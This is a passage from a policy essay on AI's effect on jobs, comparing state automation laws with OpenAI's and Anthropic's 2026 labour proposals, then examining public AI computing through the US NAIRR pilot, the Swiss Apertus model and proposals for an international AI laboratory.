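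This spending is good evidence of how the donors want governments to regulate advanced models, but weak evidence of their views on laws that protect jobs. Both committees focus mainly on safety and transparency rules, and on whether states or Congress should write them. Brockman gave his own money, so his donation does not establish OpenAI's position. Still, a broad federal override of state AI laws could cancel a state's human-review law along with its model-safety law. Anyone who campaigns for such an override without an exception for employment rules is accepting that risk on workers' behalf.

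### OpenAI's April 2026 paper

OpenAI set out its ideas about jobs in a 13-page paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. It suggests moving taxation from wages towards capital gains and corporate income, and "exploring new approaches such as taxes related to automated labor", as Angelo quotes it. The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) describes several other proposals:

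- A public wealth fund, partly financed by AI companies, would pay returns directly to citizens.
- Unemployment benefits and wage insurance would rise automatically when job losses from AI passed a set level.
- Employers would try a 32-hour working week.

OpenAI's policy paper also calls for workers to have a formal voice in how employers use AI, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Backs 32-Hour Workweeks and Portable Benefits in New Policy Paper*. This could limit employers if workers were able to refuse a system, but it would have little force if employers only had to consult them.

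OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory", so the company has not promised to support any of them. Fortune (2026) reports that critics saw the paper as a cover for "regulatory nihilism", and Salvaggio's *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial* (2026) treats it as advertising ahead of OpenAI's share offering. Both criticisms are about motive, which is hard to establish. But OpenAI wrote that governments might tax automated labour, and opponents can quote this if the company fights such a tax.

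### Anthropic's June 2026 proposals

Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* and the company's accompanying economic framework are more specific. Amodei writes that lasting job losses are "undesirable and dangerous" and that governments should slow them, accepting some inefficiency in return. Anthropic (2026) ties its recommendations to the unemployment rate:

| Unemployment | What Anthropic proposes |
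|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for all working-age adults, wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for companies that retrain and keep staff |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, help for particular industries, rules and incentives that slow the loss of jobs |
| Above historical peaks | Long-term income support, possibly paid for by taxes on capital gains, consumption or AI use |

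The promise to support rules on the pace of job losses is the closest either company comes to accepting a limit on automation. Anthropic adds that such rules must apply to every company, because a company that slows down alone "simply cedes the market", as in the prisoner's dilemma.

The 10% threshold is a long way off. Unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, and Anthropic's economist Peter McCrory saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market, according to Fortune (2026). With an assumed labour force of 170 million, the rate would reach 10% only after nearly 10 million more people had lost work:

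(10% − 4.2%) × 170 million ≈ 9.9 million

The case for waiting is reasonable, because limits imposed too early would sacrifice cheaper services and new jobs to prevent a harm that may never happen. But the unemployment rate might not show the trouble that young people already seem to have entering certain careers. If a million of them failed to find work, the rate could rise by just 0.6 percentage points. Anthropic says governments should also watch wages and labour force participation, but it does not say what level of either would justify slowing automation.

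Timing is also a problem. Amodei complains in his essay that legislation takes years while AI changes in months. If Congress waited until unemployment reached 10% to start writing rules on the pace of automation, many of the jobs would be gone before the rules took effect. Congress could avoid this by passing the rules now with an automatic trigger, as OpenAI suggests for benefits.

### Limits, taxes and compensation compared

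| Measure | Latest position | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois and Nevada bans on replacement | Enacted in 2025 | Limits which work AI does |
| California AB 33, delivery vehicles | Inactive since September 2025 | Would limit it |
| Colorado HB 1286, heavy trucks | Sent to the governor in May 2026 | Would limit it |
| California SB 1246, remote staff for taxis | Passed by the state Senate in 2026 | Would slow automation by raising its cost |
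| California SB 947, human review | Takes effect in July 2027 | Limits AI's role in discipline and dismissal |
| California SB 951, layoff notices | Takes effect in January 2027 | Requires disclosure only |
| New York LOADinG Act | Expires in July 2028 | Limits which public work AI does |
| New York Workforce Stabilization Act | Proposed | Would tax companies that replace many workers |
| OpenAI: taxes on automated labour | An idea for discussion | Would tax automation |
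| OpenAI: wealth fund and automatic benefits | An idea for discussion | Would compensate people |
| Anthropic: tax credits for keeping staff | Proposed for current conditions | Would slow automation |
| Anthropic: wage insurance and investment accounts | Proposed for current conditions | Would compensate people |
| Anthropic: rules on the pace of job losses | Supported at about 10% unemployment | Would slow automation |
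| Anthropic: levies on AI use | A possibility at record unemployment | Would tax automation |

State legislators have mostly chosen limits. The labs prefer compensation, along with taxes and slower automation at some later date, and neither lab proposes reserving a particular occupation for people. The labs may take this position to avoid limits on what they can sell, or because their managers sincerely agree with the many economists who think compensation does less damage than a ban.

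The companies that build driverless vehicles openly opposed AB 33, which directly threatened their product. The frontier labs have not yet faced a comparable bill, such as one requiring a person to write most of a company's software or answer its customers' calls. Their absence from the list of AB 33's opponents therefore does not show that they would accept a limit on their own best-selling products.

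### What a lab's support is worth

A policy paper commits a company to very little. Suppose an automation tax would cost a lab $2 billion a year, and that publishing a paper in favour of it raises its chance of passing by 0.1 percentage points. The expected cost to the lab is $2 million a year, which it might happily pay for good publicity. If the lab hired lobbyists and raised the chance by 10 points, the expected cost would be $200 million a year, so a company that does this probably wants the tax.

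Anthropic has given this stronger kind of support to other laws. Amodei says it helped pass California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which make frontier developers more open about safety. Those laws regulate Anthropic itself, so it was supporting a burden on its own business, though probably a lighter one than a limit on sales would be. Amodei also promises "substantial financial backing" for the company's proposals on both jobs and model testing. Its grants for economic research could improve future policy but do not help any particular bill pass.

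New York already has a bill that would test what both labs say about laws that protect jobs. Under the Workforce Stabilization Act, a corporation that used AI to replace more workers than a fixed threshold allows would pay an extra tax equal to 2% of its business income. The design is crude, because a company with $50 million in income would owe $1 million whether it exceeded the threshold by one worker or by a thousand. OpenAI could reasonably object to that and still lobby for a version that charged for each job replaced.

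## Public alternatives: shared computing in the United States and a Swiss model

Besides regulating AI companies, governments can pay for AI research themselves. The United States gives academics access to computing power through the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR). In Switzerland, two public universities and a public supercomputing centre have trained a language model, Apertus. Both programmes are small compared with a frontier lab, and the people who run them do not expect to match one.

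### How the National AI Research Resource works

The National Science Foundation (NSF), a US agency that funds academic research, launched NAIRR as a pilot in January 2024. Researchers and teachers at American institutions apply by describing their project. Successful applicants get time on a supercomputer or a company's cloud service, or access to data, models and software, but no cash. Federal agencies supply some of these resources, and companies and nonprofits contribute the rest.

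The pilot had supported more than 800 research projects by September 2026, according to the news site MeriTalk. ExecutiveGov's *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource* reports more than 25 private and nonprofit partners. Neither figure measures the pilot's results. Some of the projects might have found chips elsewhere, and a project that received a few hours of cloud time counts as much as one that received months on a supercomputer.

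On 1 September NSF announced an operations centre that will run NAIRR's website, coordinate the suppliers and train users. The San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead it, together with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The new centre is meant to turn the successful parts of the pilot into a lasting service, but NAIRR has no permanent legal status. In 2026 a bipartisan group of senators reintroduced a bill that would grant that status. Until Congress passes such a law, a student starting a five-year doctorate cannot count on NAIRR lasting until they finish.

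In August 2026 NSF also announced a $100 million programme for up to ten state or regional AI hubs. Community College Daily's *NSF launches $100M AI hub program* (2026) reports that each hub will receive $4–12 million over five years, and that proposals were due on 4 November. NSF's money will pay for coordination, training for teaching staff and workforce programmes, while the hubs' partners, including universities, businesses, foundations and local governments, must secure the computers.

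This division makes some sense, because even $12 million would buy only 400 chips at the price of $30,000 each assumed earlier. But it favours regions that already have rich universities or generous companies. A state with neither will struggle to put together a proposal, although its researchers probably need the help most.

### One commercial training run in chip-hours

NAIRR has no fixed capacity, because it relies on machines that belong to its partners. An invented but generous case gives an idea of the scale. Suppose all 800 projects had four chips each, which is typical for a published paper on large AI models, and ran them day and night for a year:

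800 × 4 × 24 × 365 ≈ 28 million chip-hours

In late 2024 xAI was training its Grok model on 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Stanford HAI's *Expanding Academia’s Role in Public Sector AI* (2024). That cluster could supply

100,000 × 24 = 2.4 million chip-hours a day

so it would need about 12 days to do a year's work for all 800 projects. A 100-day training run on the same cluster would take 240 million chip-hours. The University of Texas at Austin, which made one of the largest academic purchases of the time, bought 600 H100s. They would need about 46 years to complete that run.

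NSF accepts that it cannot close this gap. FedScoop's *NSF's AI agenda* reports that Ellen Zegura, the acting head of NSF's computing directorate, said the agency "will be priced out of" the highest end. NSF wants to give a wide range of researchers access "one level down". Zegura added that they must stay within "shooting distance" of the frontier, because otherwise nobody can take a promising idea from a first test to a large trial. How close they need to be depends on the idea. A method for finding errors in training data may work equally well on small and large models. But researchers one level down cannot study a dangerous ability that appears only in the largest models.

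Another difficulty with relying on donated computing is that companies have the most reason to cut donations when academics find chips hardest to get. In November 2025, Nvidia's finance chief said that cloud providers were "sold out" and that customers were using all the Nvidia chips already installed. When demand is that high, a company that can rent out a chip for $3 an hour loses $3 million in sales by donating a million hours. If the chips would otherwise sit idle, the same donation costs little more than the electricity.

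Donors may also gain some influence. A student who learns to work on one company's cloud will probably keep using it, and a researcher who uses a company's free chips to look for faults in its models has a reason to soften any criticism. Still, lending chips gives a company less control than supplying the data and the staff to process it, as Meta did in its research on the 2020 election. NAIRR would also have less computing to lend without the companies.

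### Do academics lack chips?

NAIRR rests on the belief that a shortage of computing power holds academics back. Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, called the gap between large companies and less prestigious universities the "compute divide". They examined 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences and found that companies and the world's top 50 universities had increased their participation in the main AI conferences since deep learning took off in 2012.

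The divide is easiest to see in the largest models. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examines 650 notable models. Among the quarter that used the most computing power for their time, universities built about 65% in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022, companies working alone built 16 and universities working alone built one.

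Academics adapted by choosing other work. In fields where papers came to mention large-scale computing more often, purely academic teams wrote a smaller share of those fields' papers. Many also turned to models that companies had already trained. The number of papers on Google's language model BERT at the NeurIPS conference more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. Besiroglu and colleagues fear that outsiders will be less able to scrutinise the most influential models. They want public computing power to go to research companies are likely to neglect, such as safety, interpretability, and models for neglected diseases or less common languages.

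Researchers themselves, however, put people ahead of chips. Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024), in *Resource Democratization*, surveyed AI researchers in the United States for Georgetown University and received 410 complete and 123 partial responses. They asked what had mattered to the success of each person's most significant recent project:

| Resource | Rated very or extremely important |
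|---|---|
| Specialised knowledge, talent or skills | 90% |
| Large amounts of computing power | 52% |
| Unique data | 51% |

If their budget doubled, 52% of the researchers surveyed would first hire people, while about a fifth would first buy computing power. They had also rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or researchers than for lack of chips. Academics and company researchers reported using similar numbers of chip-hours on their most demanding projects, although the academics may have had slower chips. Academics were more likely to say that their need for computing power had grown faster than their access to it.

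The survey has two large weaknesses. Gelles and colleagues drew up a list of about 31,000 people, and fewer than 2% of them answered. They also collected the answers in spring and summer 2022, before ChatGPT drew so many researchers towards large language models.

*Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023) found that 57.4% of the language-technology researchers surveyed had been unable to run experiments because they lacked computing power. Of the 229 people who reported how many chips they could use, 62% had fewer than eight, while 15 people had access to about 86% of the total.

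These results conflict less than they seem. In the Georgetown survey, 76% had at least sometimes revised a project because of insufficient computing power, but 43% had never rejected one for that reason. A researcher can be short of chips for one experiment and still find good engineers harder to get than chips. Need also varies with the type of work. In the language-technology survey, people at small companies were among those with the fewest chips but had the least trouble running their experiments.

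Published papers suggest that much research on large models needs little equipment. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined 6,517 papers from 2022 to 2024 on foundation models, which are large models adaptable to many tasks, and surveyed 229 first authors. The median accepted paper used four chips, though a few very large projects raised the mean to 46. Chip use did not differ strongly between academia and industry. Only papers about the initial training of models, 13% of the total, used clearly more chips than the rest.

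Papers that used more computing power tended to get more citations, especially when Hao and colleagues measured the chips' total speed instead of their number. Total speed is a better measure because one new chip can do the work of several old ones. But the best-equipped institutions are often the most famous, which could account for some of the citations. Rejected papers used somewhat less computing power on average than accepted ones at ICLR, the only conference in the study that releases its rejected papers, but the two groups overlapped heavily.

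The data on chips are also poor. Only 16.5% of the papers stated how many chips the team had used. For 140 papers, Hao and colleagues could compare the published number with the author's answer, and 65 of those authors had used more chips than the paper reported. Some had not counted the chips used in experiments that were cut from the final version.

### A shortage for a minority

The studies can all be right because they measure different things. Suppose that, of 1,000 academics, 50 want to train large models but lack the chips, and the other 950 have chosen work their equipment can handle. In a survey, 95% would say they are not held back. A review of published papers would find plenty of good research done on four chips, while a count of large models would include none from universities. One Georgetown respondent described making such a choice: "I'm intentionally choosing the projects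 where I'm not blocked by these things".

Such choices are a problem only if the abandoned work mattered. Many academics lose little by studying a small model or one that a company has released. Researchers who want to know how a very large model's training data affects its behaviour lose more, because they cannot find out from the finished model without its data. The surveys and paper counts cannot measure research that nobody attempted.

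Spreading public computing power thinly would therefore help many people a little but leave nobody able to train a large model. Gelles and colleagues warn that it could widen the gaps among academics, since heavy users are the most worried about access and would probably be the first to apply. A more useful programme might reserve large blocks of computing time for a few teams and offer everyone else modest amounts, along with help from engineers.

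Hiring those engineers is hard. Computer science professors in the United States earn $113,000 a year on average, while AI research scientists at companies such as Meta earn about $335,000, according to Stanford HAI. Proposals for a full-scale NAIRR have called for $2.25 billion. If NSF spent it all on chips at $30,000 each, it could buy 75,000, fewer than xAI used in 2024, and would have nothing left for staff or electricity. The hubs programme emphasises training people, so it fits the survey answers better than a plan to buy chips would, but it does less for the minority who need large machines.

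When Gelles and colleagues asked what the government should provide, respondents chose grants most often, ahead of computing power. A grant lets researchers decide whether to spend the money on chips, data or staff. A shared public system, however, can buy and maintain machines more cheaply than hundreds of separate laboratories can.

### How the Swiss team built Apertus

Two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, released the language model Apertus (Latin for "open") in September 2025 with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). It comes in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report training both on 15 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 chips of Alps, a public supercomputer.

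CSCS supported the work with a grant of computing time, so the cost in money has to be estimated. At full scale each chip processed 723 tokens a second when training the larger model, which gives

15 trillion / 723 ≈ 20.7 billion chip-seconds ≈ 5.8 million chip-hours

The final run would have cost about $12–17 million at an assumed rental price of $2–3 per chip-hour. This estimate excludes staff, the smaller model, and all earlier experiments. The cluster on which xAI trained Grok could supply as many chip-hours in two and a half days.

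Apertus differs from most models in its rules about training data. Websites use a file called robots.txt to tell automated programs which pages not to copy. The team applied the requests that sites had in place in January 2025 to older copies of the web. For example, if a newspaper first blocked AI companies in 2024, the team removed even the articles collected from it in 2020. The team also filtered out toxic text and personal information.

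To stop the model from reciting its training data, the team used a method called the Goldfish objective. The model is not trained to predict some of the tokens in each passage, so it cannot easily reproduce the whole passage. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that this strongly suppressed word-for-word copying, even of texts that appeared 128 times in the training data.

About 40% of Apertus's training text is in languages other than English. The text covers 1,811 languages, including Romansh, one of Switzerland's four national languages. That is roughly ten times as many as earlier models known for broad coverage, such as Alibaba's Qwen3. But a language can count towards the total with very little text, so the number doesn't measure how well the model handles each one.

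The team also published its code, its data preparation scripts and intermediate versions of the model, so other researchers can check or repeat each step. However, the AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus v1.5* (2026) evaluated the public summary of the training data for a later version and gave its general information section only 48 out of 100 for clarity.

### Test results and use

Hernández-Cano and colleagues compared Apertus with OLMo 2, an equally open model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, and with Llama 3.3, whose weights Meta published without the training data. The figures are percentages, and the number after each model's name is its parameter count in billions.

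| Test | Apertus 70 | OLMo 2 32 | Llama 3.3 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 69.6 | 77.9 | 87.5 |
| General knowledge in many languages (Global-MMLU) | 62.7 | 61.3 | 77.8 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 77.6 | 88.2 | 94.8 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 30.8 | 44.3 | 60.3 |
| Programming (HumanEval, ten attempts) | 73.0 | 69.0 | 95.8 |
| Knowledge of Switzerland (SwitzerlandQA) | 67.2 | 62.2 | 74.3 |

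Llama 3.3 did better on all six, including the Apertus team's own test about Switzerland. Apertus did best on some tests of everyday reasoning. Before the final stage of training, its larger version beat every other model in the comparison on one such test, the multilingual XCOPA.

Meta trained a model of the same size on a similar amount of text, so a shortage of chips for the final run does not explain the gap. The Swiss team says most rival models had an extra stage of training on problems with checkable answers, which improves mathematics and programming. The data rules probably reduced performance as well. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which has built on Apertus, says that truly open developers have to do without some data and that this affects performance. But OLMo 2 is just as open, and it beat Apertus at mathematics with less than half the parameters. Part of that difference may come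 from Apertus's broad range of languages and its strict treatment of websites' requests, and part from experience.

When Apertus came out, it was already about two years behind the best American models, an engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses it, estimated in Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* The article also quotes early users who called the model "unusable". The team released version 1.5 in July 2026. It accepts images and sound, reasons better and follows instructions more closely, but it is an extension of the first model. The team trained the 70-billion-parameter version on another 2 trillion tokens, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland*. Version 2.0 should follow in 2027.

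People had downloaded Apertus more than four million times by September 2026. Automated systems can download a model repeatedly, so the number of known uses is more informative. Swissinfo reports at least 70 deployments outside the project and more than 100 derived versions. The canton of Ticino is moving its automatic translation of official documents to Apertus. Its migration office benefits most because it handles sensitive papers in many languages. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) says that Bajour, a news outlet in Basel, uses the model to search years of transcripts from the cantonal parliament.

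The Zurich agency Liip compared Apertus 1.5 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on 20 questions. OpenAI's model gave the better answer to six and Apertus to two, and the other 12 were ties. The original Apertus had lost to an older OpenAI model by nine to three, with eight ties. Liip had not yet used Apertus in its work for clients, mainly because the model's answers did not always stick to the sources provided.

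### What public money changed

The Allen Institute, which began with private money, is as open as the Swiss team, so public funding was not necessary for openness. Ticino could also have kept its documents private without a public model, by running Llama on its own computers. Public money paid for choices that a company would find hard to justify to investors. Few customers will pay for Romansh, and a developer that discards useful text at the request of website owners makes its product worse while its competitors keep the text.

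Imanol Schlag, one of the leaders of the Apertus team, says in EPFL's announcement that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". It would fail as a source of frontier capability, but it works as a research tool and as a base for local services. Scientists can search its training data to find out whether the model has learned a fact or copied it, which is impossible with Claude or ChatGPT.

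The project also shows that a public developer can accept rules that companies often describe as too burdensome. The test scores do not isolate the rules' effect on performance, because the team changed many things at once. Training two otherwise identical models, one with the excluded websites and one without, would give a better estimate, and a public laboratory would have no commercial reason to hide the result.

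### Slowness, politics and duplication

Critics can fairly call public programmes slow. NAIRR is still a pilot after almost three years, and the regional hubs will need time to obtain machines after they win their grants. The Artificialy engineer says that two years is "enormous" in a field that changes every three months. He is right about chatbots competing for customers, but a two-year-old design may be good enough for a translation service or a study of training data. Delay does the most harm in safety research, where findings about an old model may not apply to the models people are using.

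Another objection is that public money follows the government's priorities. NSF says that its hubs respond to recommendations in a July 2026 report by Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. FedScoop describes the agency as supporting the Genesis Mission, a White House programme led by the Energy Department to build a national AI platform. An academic whose work might embarrass the government could do badly in such a system, but might do no better with a company, and voters can at least replace a government. The best protection is expert review of each application on its merits, which the proposed change to federal grant rules would weaken.

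Public projects may also repeat work others have already done. The computing time for the larger Apertus model could have given about 160 academic projects four chips each for a year. Apertus uses a significant share of Switzerland's public computing power, and its community lead, Oleg Lavrovsky, acknowledges that people disagree about this.

Defenders can argue that a public model provides insurance even if it duplicates existing ones. Academics who depend on companies' open models could lose access to new ones if the companies stopped releasing them, as biologists found when Google DeepMind withheld AlphaFold 3's code. A country that had never trained a large model would then have nobody who knew how to do it. This is a good argument for having some public or nonprofit models, but it weakens with each additional one. Because OLMo already exists, the case for funding Apertus depends on its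 languages, its data rules and the people it trains. Open developers could also divide the work by sharing data and tests.

### Proposals for an international laboratory

Several countries together might be able to afford frontier AI research that one country's science agency could not. Some researchers and politicians have proposed an international AI laboratory modelled on CERN, the particle physics centre near Geneva that European governments fund jointly. If 20 governments each gave $500 million a year, the laboratory's annual budget would be $10 billion. That is a quarter of what OpenAI raised in March 2025, but far more than any university can spend. China offers some precedent for public spending on large models. Besiroglu and colleagues note that Chinese research organisations produced a notable share of the large models built outside industry, and that government-sponsored laboratories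 there offered unrivalled support.

A joint laboratory could also ease the race between its members, who would have less reason to rush if they all received the same model at the same time. It would not slow companies or countries that stayed outside, and might push them to go faster.

The comparison with CERN is weaker than it looks, because governments let physicists there publish results that have little commercial or military use, and a frontier model has both uses. Members of an international AI laboratory would have to agree on who may use its models, whether to publish the weights and who can order a model shut down. Each member would also be tempted to keep the most valuable results for its own companies or army. A laboratory that built smaller models and tested those of private labs would avoid some of these disputes and cost much less, but it would depend on the labs for access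 to their models.

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that competition and the pursuit of economic growth push developers to put speed ahead of safety. They propose a deeper change, treating AI as a commons that people own and govern together, and they favour AI that works as a tool over AI that acts by itself. Their point about competition resembles the prisoner's dilemma between labs. They also write that developers in a growth-oriented economy would be training AI to pursue exponential growth as a goal. However, developers train models on text, tasks and ratings, so a company's wish to grow does not automatically become the model's goal, although it can affect which tasks and ratings the company chooses.

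Public ownership alone would not solve the problem they describe either, because governments can also race each other. An international laboratory's founding treaty would have to define the laboratory's purpose and give someone the power to delay a model its members were eager to use.
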